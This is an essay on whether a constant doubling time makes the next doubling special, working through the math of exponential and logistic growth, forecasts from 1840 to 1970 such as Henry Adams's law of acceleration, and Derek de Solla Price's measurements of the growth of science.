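# The historical argument against a technological singularity: does a constant doubling time make the next doubling special?

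## What a doubling time is and how the argument runs

A technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or so deep that nobody can foresee life after it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes two early statements of the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later named the idea, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based much of his case on long records of regular growth,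 including growth in the power of information technology, which he estimated was doubling about every year.

The historical argument is an objection to that use of the record. Technology, science and economic output had all doubled many times before anyone forecast a singularity, and a curve that doubles at a steady pace has the same shape wherever an observer stands on it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the objection in its best-known form in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If Benjamin Franklin had charted progress in 1800, Kelly wrote, his chart too would have shown the singularity arriving at that very moment. (Franklin died in 1790, but nothing hangs on that.)

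Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because he thought people still held the belief he had attacked, and some prominent people do. In July 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same on X.

### Growth that looks the same from every date

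Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each period. A quantity that grows in this way always needs the same time to become twice as large, and that time is its doubling time, T. If x0 is the level on some starting date and t is the number of years since then, the level is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gives the rule that the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth per year. The 70 is 100 · ln 2, rounded, and the rule works only for fairly low rates. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the examples of a bank account earning 1 per cent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, which doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, corresponds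 to growth of about 60 per cent a year.

Now move the starting date. Let an observer begin counting s years later:

x(s + t) = x0 · 2^((s + t)/T) = 2^(s/T) · x(t)

The later observer sees the old curve multiplied by a constant, 2^(s/T). Dividing by the level on the observer's own date, x(s), cancels that constant, so the result, x(s + t)/x(s) = 2^(t/T), does not depend on s.

A quantity that doubles every 20 years grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. An observer in 1900 finds that it stood at half its present level in 1880 and a quarter in 1860, and expects it to double by 1920. An observer in 2000 finds the same ratios for 1980 and 1960, and expects it to double by 2020. The level in 2000 is 32 times the level in 1900, but because the ratios are the same, neither observer could work out the date from the shape of the curve.

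On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks flat in the distant past and steep in the recent past. The apparent turning point, or "knee", over which Kurzweil and his critics later quarrelled, moves whenever someone redraws the axes. Kelly's essay includes plots by Philip Winston that show the effect. Winston drew a curve that rises almost vertically at the thirty-year mark, then extended it by ten years. The stretch that had looked vertical now looked almost flat, and a new vertical stretch appeared at the right-hand edge. Altman, too, accepts the point in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve.

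Kelly's main evidence is weaker than Winston's. He relied on a chart from Kurzweil's book that has logarithmic scales on both axes and counts time backwards from the present. Such a chart makes any data seem to converge on the present. Kurzweil called Kelly's use of it invalid. The algebra above doesn't depend on a chart and is a better basis for Kelly's claim.

People sometimes express the same thought by calling exponential curves "scale-free". The programming blog amitp (2005) did so, and a commenter, Keith Duggar, pointed out that the doubling time is itself a scale. A function p(x) is scale-free if multiplying x by any number b only multiplies the function by a constant, which *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* writes as p(bx) = g(b)p(x). Only power laws, such as x squared, have this property. Stretching the time axis of an exponential by a factor of two produces a different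 exponential, with a different doubling time.

An exponential has a time scale, T, but no distinguished date. Growth as the square of time is nearly the opposite: it has no time scale, but the zero from which time is measured is a distinguished date. The historical argument relies only on the exponential's lack of such a date. It does not imply that pace is unimportant. A society whose technology doubles every 18 months differs greatly from one whose technology doubles every 70 years, even though the two curves would look identical if their time axes were rescaled.

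### What each doubling adds

During one doubling time the quantity grows from x to 2x, so it adds x, as much as existed at the start. Bartlett illustrates this with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. For example, the fourth square holds 8 grains, and the first three together hold 7.

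Similarly, if annual consumption of a resource such as oil doubles every ten years, people consume as much in any ten years as in all the years before. President Carter told Americans in 1977 that in each of two decades, the 1950s and the 1960s, people had consumed more oil than in all previous history. Bartlett pointed out that this follows from growth of 7 per cent a year, which doubles consumption in about ten years.

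The historical argument depends largely on the word "each" in Carter's sentence. The claim was true of the 1950s and again of the 1960s, and it would have remained true of every following decade for as long as the doubling time held. So a claim like "we have added more in the last twenty years than in all of history" may be accurate and still give no reason to think that these twenty years stand out.

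One objection is that the latest doubling is the largest ever in absolute terms, twice the size of the one before. This is true of every doubling. Whether the absolute increase matters, or only the proportional increase, depends on what the quantity does in the world, which the formula doesn't describe.

### Constant doubling times and infinity

A quantity with a constant doubling time of 20 years reaches 1,024 times its starting level after 200 years and about a million times after 400. It eventually passes any finite level but never becomes infinite.

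If the doubling time instead halves with each doubling, so that the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, and the third 5, then infinitely many doublings fit into 20 + 10 + 5 + ... = 40 years.

| Doublings completed | Level | Year reached, constant doubling time | Year reached, halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
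| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 400 | 39.99996 |

*Financial bubbles* (2014) works through the same process for a population of two that initially grows at 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.3 and the third 8.7, and the population passes every finite number before 69.3 years have elapsed.

Year 40 in the table is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the value in a model goes to infinity. For an observer in year 20 the next doubling will take 10 years, while for an observer in year 30 it will take 5, and both can calculate how long remains until year 40. The dates therefore lack the symmetry that Kelly relied on.

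A shrinking doubling time is not enough to make a quantity infinite at a finite date, however. If successive doublings take 20 years, then 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 and so on, growth is super-exponential. But the total time, 20 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...) years, has no upper bound, so the quantity stays finite on every date. Kurzweil claims that the rate of exponential growth in information technology is itself growing exponentially, which would also be faster than exponential growth but finite on every date.

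Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and hardly anyone predicts one. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including infinite progress, which he found few people, if any, thought plausible. He also complained that critics confuse the technological idea with the mathematical one and then dismiss it as unphysical.

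His complaint is fair, and it limits the historical argument. Showing that an exponential never reaches infinity refutes almost nobody. The argument has to be aimed at forecasters who infer from a record of steady doublings that a break is close. If someone instead expects a break because machines will start to design machines, the shape of the past curve is much less relevant.

### The argument in premises

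The singularity forecast is roughly that because a quantity has doubled regularly for a long time, its next doubling will change the world far more than earlier ones did. The historical argument against this forecast has three premises and two conclusions.

1. The quantity has grown with a constant doubling time through many doublings.
2. A curve with a constant doubling time looks the same, in proportion to the current level, from every date on it.
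3. Therefore the record of growth alone marks out no doubling.
4. Nothing else marks out the next doubling either: it crosses no threshold, meets no limit and has the same causes as the doublings before it.
5. Therefore the next doubling will probably change the world about as much as earlier doublings did.

Anyone who accepts a constant doubling time must also accept that the growth record alone does not make any one doubling special. This conclusion is close to a theorem, but it concerns only what follows from the record. Felten similarly writes that exponential growth does not in itself make a quantity special.

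The prediction about the next doubling is much bolder, and no growth curve could establish it. It depends on facts about the world and on an assumption that people who use the argument rarely state, that equal proportional increases have roughly equal effects. Kevin Kenny gave some support for this assumption in a comment on Felten's post on the CITP Blog, where he observed that people mostly perceive ratios. The step from a clerk who takes a minute over a ledger entry to a tabulator that makes a hundred entries a second was enormous, but nobody would notice another hundred operations a second on a modern computer. Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads illustrates how the assumption can fail. A lake owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The fish had survived every earlier doubling, and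 they died because of the absolute amount of water covered.

Kelly moves too quickly from the modest conclusion to the bold one. He argues that because an exponential seems to shoot upward at any end point, the singularity is a "phantom" and even "meaningless". The steep edge of the chart is a phantom, but Vinge's singularity was the arrival of intellects greater than human ones, which could happen or not regardless of how any chart looks. Kelly has other doubts about that event, including a suspicion that human minds may not be clever enough to build something cleverer, but these don't depend on the symmetry of exponentials.

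### If earlier changes only seemed decisive, and if they were real

Someone living through the present doubling may reply that anyone can see how much is changing without a curve. The historical counterargument takes one of two forms, depending on what the earlier doublings were like.

Perhaps the earlier doublings only seemed to change the world, and the people who lived through them were wrong to feel that theirs was the decisive one. The feeling would then be weak evidence, because people have it whether or not their doubling is decisive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people mistake an ordinary doubling for the decisive one nine times in ten, and that they always recognise a decisive one. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent chance that the present doubling is decisive, and then notices the feeling, should raise that chance to 11 per cent.

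The feeling of living through a decisive period is only weak evidence for a singularity, but that does not count as evidence against one. People may also lack the feeling during a real transition. Kelly thinks that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it at all, and jokes about cavemen who fail to notice that they have begun to talk. Altman makes a related remark about AI, that "wonders become routine". If they are right, people could infer as little from the absence of the feeling as from its presence. This form of the counterargument rules out appeals to the feeling, but not appeals to measurements that would differ between a decisive period and an ordinary one.

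Alternatively, the earlier doublings may really have changed the world. In Bactra's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued half in jest that the singularity has already happened and is usually called the industrial revolution. The symptoms he listed were unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, the collapse of old limits of space and time, and vast inhuman systems of information and control, by which he meant markets and bureaucracies. In his view it was over by the end of 1918. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's piece, adds that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would find the rhythm of working life almost unrecognisable now.

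If past doublings greatly changed how people live, the next one probably will too. A transformative doubling is one that brings such a change, while a special doubling changes the world far more than earlier doublings did. On this form of the counterargument, the coming doubling is transformative but not special. That is little comfort, because an upheaval on the scale of the nineteenth century would be no easier to live through because it had precedents. This form of the argument is compatible with Altman's prediction of vast change, but not with his remark to the podcast that "This is the moment."

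Shalizi's example partly conflicts with the argument, because he picked out a single long century as *the* singularity rather than describing a series of similar upheavals, one per doubling. If he is right about the industrial revolution, at least one stretch of history was special as well as transformative, and a defender of the historical argument must weaken the claim that no doubling is special to the claim that special doublings are rare.

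### Four ways the argument could fail

The objections concern whether growth will speed up and whether growth at the same speed will start to matter more. A person may answer yes to one question and no to the other.

The doubling time may not have been constant. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, hold that population and economic output grew faster than exponentially for most of known history. If so, the historical record itself might imply a date for a singularity.

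Growth may stay smooth and still reach a fixed threshold at which its effects change in kind. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded to Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but noted that the early internet's growth from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes interested a few thousand scientists, whereas its growth from 10 million to 20 million had far greater consequences.

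Growth may meet a limit. In Bartlett's example, bacteria that double every minute fill their bottle at noon, so it is still half empty at 11:59.

The cause of growth may also change. If machines took over from people the work of designing better machines, the doubling time under human researchers would be a poor guide to the next one.

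## What earlier generations said about their own time, 1840 to 1970

Most of the evidence that people have always thought their own time decisive consists of quotations, and several good ones survive from between 1840 and 1970. Most of the speakers marvelled at particular machines, or at the faster pace of change in general, and gave no rate of growth. The exception is the American historian Henry Adams, who estimated a doubling time and later put dates on his forecasts.

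### Patents and the telegraph

Henry Ellsworth, who ran the United States Patent Office from 1835 to 1845, wrote in a report that the yearly advance of the arts "taxes our credulity" and seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". The newspaper item *Saw End to Invention* dates the report to 31 January 1844. Later readers often took him to mean that little was left to invent. Time magazine, for example, wrote that many people agreed with Ellsworth that science must be "near the end of its rope".

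Ellsworth was astonished by progress, but the rest of his report shows that he expected more. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) quotes a summary that Eber Jeffery published in 1940. Ellsworth asked Congress for more space and equipment, and he expected advances in telegraphy, railways, medicine, sugar refining, textiles and farming. A year later, in the U.S. Patent Office's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents for 1844*, he wrote of the new electric telegraph, "Distance is annihilated -- thought has found a competitor."

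The number of patents issued each year was hardly growing. The office issued 435 in 1837 and 502 in 1844, fewer than in 1843, and more patents expired in 1844 than began. But applications rose from 819 in 1843 to 1,045 in 1844 and, according to the U.S. Patent Office's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents for 1845*, to 1,246 in 1845. At that pace they would have doubled in a little over three years.

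Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, reads Ellsworth's famous sentence as a flourish about the rapid growth of patents. Patents did grow from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, doubling on average about every ten and a half years, but Ellsworth was writing at the flat beginning of that curve. He seems to have been reacting to the telegraph and a few other inventions, and he would probably have felt the same if nobody had counted patents.

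### Wallace's count of inventions

Near the end of the century, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, did try to count. In *The Wonderful Century*, Wallace (1898) judged that the nineteenth century was best compared with "the whole preceding historical period" rather than with any single earlier century. The Literary Digest reported that he was tempted to extend the comparison back to the Stone Age.

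A review in The Speaker quoted his tally of thirteen first-rank inventions in the nineteenth century, against five in all earlier time, or seven on a more generous count. The newspaper summary *Inventions of the Century* printed his list, which includes railways, steamships, the telegraph, the telephone, matches, photography, anaesthetics and antiseptic surgery.

A rise from 7 inventions to 20 in a hundred years is about one and a half doublings, or one every 66 years. At that pace, the first of the seven earlier inventions would date from about 1615, but printing is much older than that. Wallace's figures therefore don't fit a constant doubling time. Either invention had sped up, or he counted recent inventions more generously than old ones. His inclusion of matches suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, because it is hard to believe that the centuries before 1800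 produced only seven things as useful as a match.

Wallace expected the century to prove "the beginning of a new era of human progress", though he did not say how fast that progress would be, and he also listed the century's failures. Some reviewers were less enthusiastic. The Critic's *The Wonderful Century* objected that a hundred-year period has no real significance. According to The Saturday Review's *The Wonderful Century*, the age seemed to believe that "the proper study of mankind is the Nineteenth Century".

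### Henry Adams and the ten-year doubling

Adams was born in 1838, and before he was six he had seen the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype arrive. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he chose coal as his single measure of progress. He wrote that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

Adams was measuring the power that people got from coal, not its weight. By his estimate, a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings over those 60 years multiply the power by 64, so the tonnage must have grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) presents Adams as a forerunner of singularity thinking but describes his figure as the doubling rate of coal extraction, which implies that mining grew faster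 than he claimed.

Adams checked the ten-year doubling time against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000-horsepower engines. Halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes. The check was loose, since he named no ship from 1835.

Adams was willing to assume that the doubling time of ten years held back to 1820. He had no statistics for the eighteenth century, so he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and added that the exact period mattered little. He tentatively extended this slower rate back to 1400. His "law of acceleration" combines a constant doubling time, for which he had some evidence, with an earlier and longer one that he guessed. Only the nineteenth-century part is the kind of record the historical argument is about.

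Adams believed that the next doublings would be unlike the earlier ones. The reason he gave in 1904 was a threshold, the fixed capacity of the human mind, and it did not require growth to speed up. The forces at society's disposal and the complexity of science kept doubling, while human minds stayed much as they were. He wrote that the average mind had already "succumbed" in 1850. If the movement went on for one more generation, it would "require a new social mind", and thought would have to "jump".

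Adams's own account weakens his argument. If the average mind gave up in 1850, society still carried on through five more doublings by 1900. People used telegraphs and dynamos that they could not have explained, and specialists each understood a part. Adams complained that perhaps one or two hundred people in the world could follow the latest mathematics, but he didn't show that society needed more people who could.

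He also predicted that bombs would double "in force and number every ten years" for as long as the rate of progress held, and that every American who lived to the year 2000 would "know how to control unlimited power". The second prediction failed. The first underestimated the force of later bombs. Four doublings would have made the bombs of 1945 sixteen times as strong as those of 1905, but the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the same war. It used a new source of energy, and extrapolating from coal could not have predicted when that source would arrive.

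### From coal to human thought

Adams made a much bolder second attempt in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which he dated 1 January 1909 and which appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, much as water passes from ice to liquid to vapour at definite critical points, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

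Adams dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. He took the length of each phase to be the square root of the one before, so the Religious Phase that preceded these 300 years must have lasted 90,000. The next phase, which he called Electric, would last what he put at about 17 and a half years and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might run for another hundred years, in which case the last phase would end in about 2025. Fisher and Severini's statement that he expected the climax "by or before the year 2025" covers both dates, but his main calculation gave 1921.

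Adams's arithmetic has a serious flaw because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, 30 decades or 3 centuries, and his rule gives a different forecast for each.

| Unit used for the square root | Length of Electric Phase | It ends in | Length of Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 1905 | 8 months | 1905 |
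| Years (Adams's choice) | 17 years | 1917 | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 1955 | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 2073 | 132 years | 2205 |

Had he counted in months, the end would have come before he wrote the essay.

The rule also does not lead to a mathematical singularity. Taking repeated square roots of 300 gives 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on, approaching 1 rather than 0. The phases would therefore shorten to about a year each and could continue for ever. Adams put the limit of thought in 1921 only because he had run out of phases to name. He could conceive of nothing beyond the ether except pure mathematics.

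In 1917 the United States entered the First World War and revolution broke out in Russia, but Adams's formula did not concern war or revolution. By 1921 physicists were giving up the ether, for which Adams had named his final phase. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, but the match with Adams's date is a coincidence, because the date came from adding a round hundred years to a phase whose boundaries were already a matter of choice.

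Adams may not have meant this literally. He offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing". Burich's *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987) describes a long dispute over a related essay of 1910. William Jordy, whose 1952 study most biographers followed, blamed distortion and ignorance of science. A few historians have thought that Adams was deliberately taking the determinism of his day to an absurd conclusion, and Burich suspects the essay was a riddle meant to confound other historians. The dates are therefore poor evidence of what Adams believed. There is better evidence that he felt something enormous was close, because he said so repeatedly. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, the dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair had already led him to expect "infinite costless energy within a generation".

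The 1909 essay also contains something close to the historical argument. Adams imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago looking back over the history of life. Its own phase would have seemed to the ape, "as to us", "the last and briefest". Adams did not apply this reasoning to his own dates.

### Burnham, Time and the 1960s

In 1910 the Chicago architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London that a "mighty change" had come about in fifty years and that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated". He said knowledge was widening in a geometric ratio and reaching a larger share of people every year, but he gave no doubling time. He expected the next two generations to "demand and get results that would stagger us". This forecast was modest by Adams's standards, and it was correct, since two generations later people could fly across the Atlantic.

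By the 1960s, automation seemed to be growing irresistibly. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) recalls a 1966 forecast in Time that by 2000 nobody in America would need to work for a living, and every citizen would receive a government stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 money. Lanier credits a colleague with the example and retells it from memory, so the details may have changed.

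He finds it interesting that people went on working even though technology kept improving and productivity kept growing exponentially. He lists several possible reasons, including a growing population, a more unequal distribution of wealth, the work ethic's influence on law and habit, and the tendency of complicated technology to create maintenance jobs. On this account, Time was roughly right about how fast productivity would grow but wrong about its effects, a mistake forecasters can make even when their growth curve is exactly right.

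Lanier also remembers a "giddy feeling" of accelerating social change. Someone could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and gay rights as a curve that shot upward in about 1969, though nobody did at the time. Lanier was nine that year and wrote the memory down three decades later, while arguing against Kurzweil's exponential curves, so it is weak evidence of what adults then expected.

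### Which statements survive

Anyone who looks for quotations to show that people in every age thought their own time was decisive will find them. The patent stories complicate the usual worry that striking statements survive while complacent ones disappear.

Charles Duell, who ran the Patent Office from 1898 to 1901, never said that everything that can be invented has been invented, though he is famous for it. Sass traced the line from a set of 1985 advertisements to a 1984 book, which had taken it from a 1981 book that gave no source. Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* records that in 1902 Duell said earlier advances would "appear totally insignificant" beside those of the new century, and that he almost wished he could live his life over again to see them. Hardly anyone remembers this statement, which is about as excited as anything in Adams, while the false quotation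 survives because it is funny.

So people do remember complacency, or invent it, when later events make it look foolish. They forget the ordinary expectation that the next ten years will be much like the last ten. In his report for 1844, for example, Ellsworth writes enthusiastically about the telegraph for a few paragraphs, but he gives far more space to fees, the law on extending patents, examiners' salaries, crowded storerooms and the best way to plough.

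Adams wrote that scientists in the mid-nineteenth century took it for granted that the acceleration could not last, an opinion that has since been forgotten. Two generations talked, with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, of a "stationary period" that would follow the burst of new power. According to Adams, men who were old in the 1840s died believing in it, and scientific opinion began to shift only at the end of the 1880s. If he remembered accurately, educated people spent several of the six doublings between 1840 and 1900 expecting growth to level off, rather than expecting the next doubling to transform everything.

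The witnesses were also unusual people. A patent commissioner, an eminent naturalist, a city planner and the great-grandson of a president were all close to the fastest changes, and had the leisure or the duty to write about them. Their writing provides little evidence of how a farm labourer or a domestic servant experienced the same years. What happened in homes and at work is a better guide to most people's experience.

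### Were the changes equally large?

The economic historian Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in the United States more than any other period. In 1870 almost every household carried its own water and burned wood or coal for heat. By 1940 most city homes had running water, sewers, gas and electricity, and often a telephone, although change reached farms much later. Gordon argues that the large changes since 1970 have been mostly in entertainment, communication and computing, while kitchens, bathrooms and the speed of travel have changed much less.

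American output per person grew at a little over 2 per cent a year in the century before 1970 and a little under 2 per cent in the decades after, so a doubling took between thirty and forty years in both periods. If Gordon is right, doublings of similar length had very different effects. That would count against the bolder form of the historical argument, which depends on the assumption that equal proportional increases matter equally.

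Gordon's explanation is that many of the great improvements, such as bringing running water into a house, could happen only once. The telegraph is an even clearer example. Ellsworth gave the speed of its signals as 188,000 miles a second, which is about the speed of light, so no later invention has improved on it by much. Messages have since become far cheaper and more numerous, but the step from the speed of a horse or train to the speed of electricity was special, and Ellsworth was right to be amazed by it.

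Gordon's ranking is a judgement that gives great weight to health, comfort and relief from drudgery. Someone who cared more about access to information would rate the years since 1970 higher. But to defend the claim that every doubling changed life equally, a critic would have to find a weighting that rates all the periods equally, and there is no obvious reason to expect one to exist.

At several dates between 1840 and 1970, well-placed people thought they were living through a break in history, and some of them were right about the size of the changes around them. Adams, Burnham and Duell expected still greater changes to follow, and in the next sixty years most American households got electricity, indoor plumbing and a car. The testimony and the economic history together show that the feeling of living at a turning point is common and can be accurate. They support a weaker claim than the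 one usually made, because they don't show that people had the feeling during every doubling or that it was justified each time.

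## Price's measurements of the growth of science, from 1951

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, had better data than Henry Adams, who had figures for coal and guessed at the rest. Price's data was better because scientists publish their work in dated journals that anyone can count. He found that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for nearly three centuries, one of the longest records offered for a constant doubling time. He used it to derive a statistic about living scientists, which people still quote as a sign that the present is extraordinary, and to forecast that the growth would have to end.

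### Papers, journals and scientists

Price presented his first results at a congress in 1950, where, according to the magazine Discover, he suggested that the growth was a characteristic of science itself. The published version, *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951), compared a broad field with a narrow one. The broad field was physics, for which he plotted the running total of papers summarised in the journal *Physics Abstracts* since 1900. Apart from gaps around the two world wars, the total doubled every ten or eleven years. The narrow field was the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. It began with effectively a single paper in 1760, and the number of papers doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880. After that, mathematicians added roughly the same number each year, so the growth was no longer exponential.

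Price compared research to exploration. Each discovery in unknown territory attracts more explorers, but once the research front moves on, the field stops attracting new researchers and a constant number of workers develop what is already familiar. Single fields can therefore slow down while science as a whole keeps doubling.

Price's book *Science Since Babylon* (1961) extended his measurements to journals. Its best-known graph, which the physicist David Goodstein reproduced in a lecture, *The Big Crunch* (1994), shows the total number of scientific journals ever founded. That total grew tenfold every 50 years from about 1700, or doubled about every 15 years. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price called doubling in 10 to 15 years a "fundamental law", as Pendlebury recalls in *Science's Go-Go Growth*.

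In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price put the total growth of science since Newton's time at a little less than a millionfold. Doubling every 15 years for three centuries gives 20 doublings, which multiply a quantity by about a million. Doubling every 10 years gives 30 doublings, which multiply it by about a billion. The 15-year end of Price's range therefore fits the whole period, while the 10-year end can only describe particular fields or shorter periods.

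Price also proposed a mechanism. Each existing paper received about one citation a year, and each new paper cited about 12 older ones. A stock of 1,200 papers would therefore supply enough citations for 100 new papers a year, which is growth of about 8 per cent. Price took this to mean that old science produces new science. However, if the literature grows by 8 per cent a year for any reason, and each new paper cites 12 old ones, the average old paper must receive about one citation a year. The citation figures therefore fit Price's mechanism without confirming it, and they don't show that the growth will last.

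### Why most scientists are always alive

Price's most famous claim, from the first pages of *Little Science, Big Science*, is that "80 to 90 percent of all the scientists that have ever lived are alive ..." as quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*.

The claim follows from the doubling time. Let N(t) be the number of people who have ever become scientists by year t, and suppose that this number doubles every T years. Suppose also that everyone lives for exactly L years after entering science. The scientists who have died by year t are then the ones who entered more than L years earlier, and there are

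N(t − L) = N(t) · 2^(−L/T)

of them. The share still alive is therefore

1 − 2^(−L/T)

If scientists live for 45 years after starting their careers, and the number who have ever lived doubles every 15 years, that number has doubled three times since the oldest living scientists began work. One-eighth of all scientists would then be dead and 87.5 per cent alive. A doubling time of 10 years would give 96 per cent alive, which is above Price's range.

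The result does not depend on the year t. The table applies the formula to a made-up scientific community that had recruited 80 people by 1750 and doubled every 15 years.

| Year | People who have ever been scientists | Dead | Alive | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 87.5% |
| 1795 | 640 | 80 | 560 | 87.5% |
| 1840 | 5,120 | 640 | 4,480 | 87.5% |
| 1885 | 40,960 | 5,120 | 35,840 | 87.5% |
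| 1930 | 327,680 | 40,960 | 286,720 | 87.5% |

An astronomer in 1795 could have said that seven-eighths of all scientists in history were alive, and so could a chemist in 1885. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made this point as soon as Price's book came out, writing in June 1963 that most scientists had been recent "from the beginning". Goodstein noted that the claim had held at any given time for nearly 300 years. Like President Carter's remark about oil, the claim is true but can't be used to distinguish one date from another.

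People still cite the share of scientists who are alive today as if it made the next doubling special. In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend rechecked the figure using the numbers of PhDs awarded in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. He assumed that scientists take their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, and found that 90 per cent were still alive. For most of the countries he had data only from 1999 and extended them backwards in a straight line, but the result is close to the 87 per cent that the formula gives for his doubling time of 18 years. He concluded that the upheavals of the past 200 years were "only the tip of the iceberg" and told readers to brace themselves. If the growth continues, his count supports the claim that more upheaval is coming, but it gives no reason to brace for the next doubling more than for any earlier one.

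The percentage of all scientists in history who are alive today does give some information about the ratio of a scientist's remaining lifetime to the doubling time. According to Goodstein, only about one in twenty of all people who have ever lived are alive today, so scientists have clearly multiplied much faster than people in general, but this comparison covers three centuries as a whole. The percentage also changes slowly when growth stops. If the number of scientists had doubled every 15 years until 1970 and the number of new recruits each year had then stayed level, about two-thirds of all scientists in history would still have been alive 45 years later, in 2015.

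### Two scientists for every person

Price did not think science could keep growing at this rate. In his 1963 book, he wrote that it had already grown by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. Two more would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" and twice as much spending on them as there was money. At a tenfold increase every 50 years, that growth would take a century. In the passage quoted by Today in Science History, Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

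The joke is a little imprecise. The New York Review of Books reported that trained scientific workers were then about 2 per cent of the American labour force, and that research took a similar share of the gross national product. A hundred times 2 per cent is two scientists per worker, not per person, and the calculation leaves out growth in population and income. Allowing for these would postpone doomsday but not prevent it. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), a study of neuroscience conferences, put the doubling time of the human population at around 50 years and lengthening. If the number of scientists kept doubling every 15 years, it would eventually exceed the whole population.

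Money could run out sooner. *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) put American spending on research and development at 3.2 per cent of national product in 1965, after 13 years of growth at 13 per cent a year, which is a doubling every 5.6 years. At that rate, five more doublings would have taken annual research spending above the entire 1965 national product by about 1993.

Price therefore expected science to follow an S-curve, which begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve

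x(t) = C / (1 + 2^(−t/T))

where C is the ceiling, T is the doubling time of the early, free growth, and t counts years from the date when x reaches half of C. The percentage growth rate at any moment is the free rate multiplied by 1 − x/C. One and a half doubling times before the halfway date, x stands at 26 per cent of its ceiling and still grows at 74 per cent of the free rate. One and a half doubling times after that date, x is at 74 per cent of the ceiling and the growth rate has fallen to 26 per cent of the free rate. These percentages are the same for any C.

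In 1965 Price stated, without a proof, that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling is. He thought the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had begun to fall short of the old growth rate in about 1950. Three doublings at 10 to 15 years each would put the "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern between 1980 and 1995.

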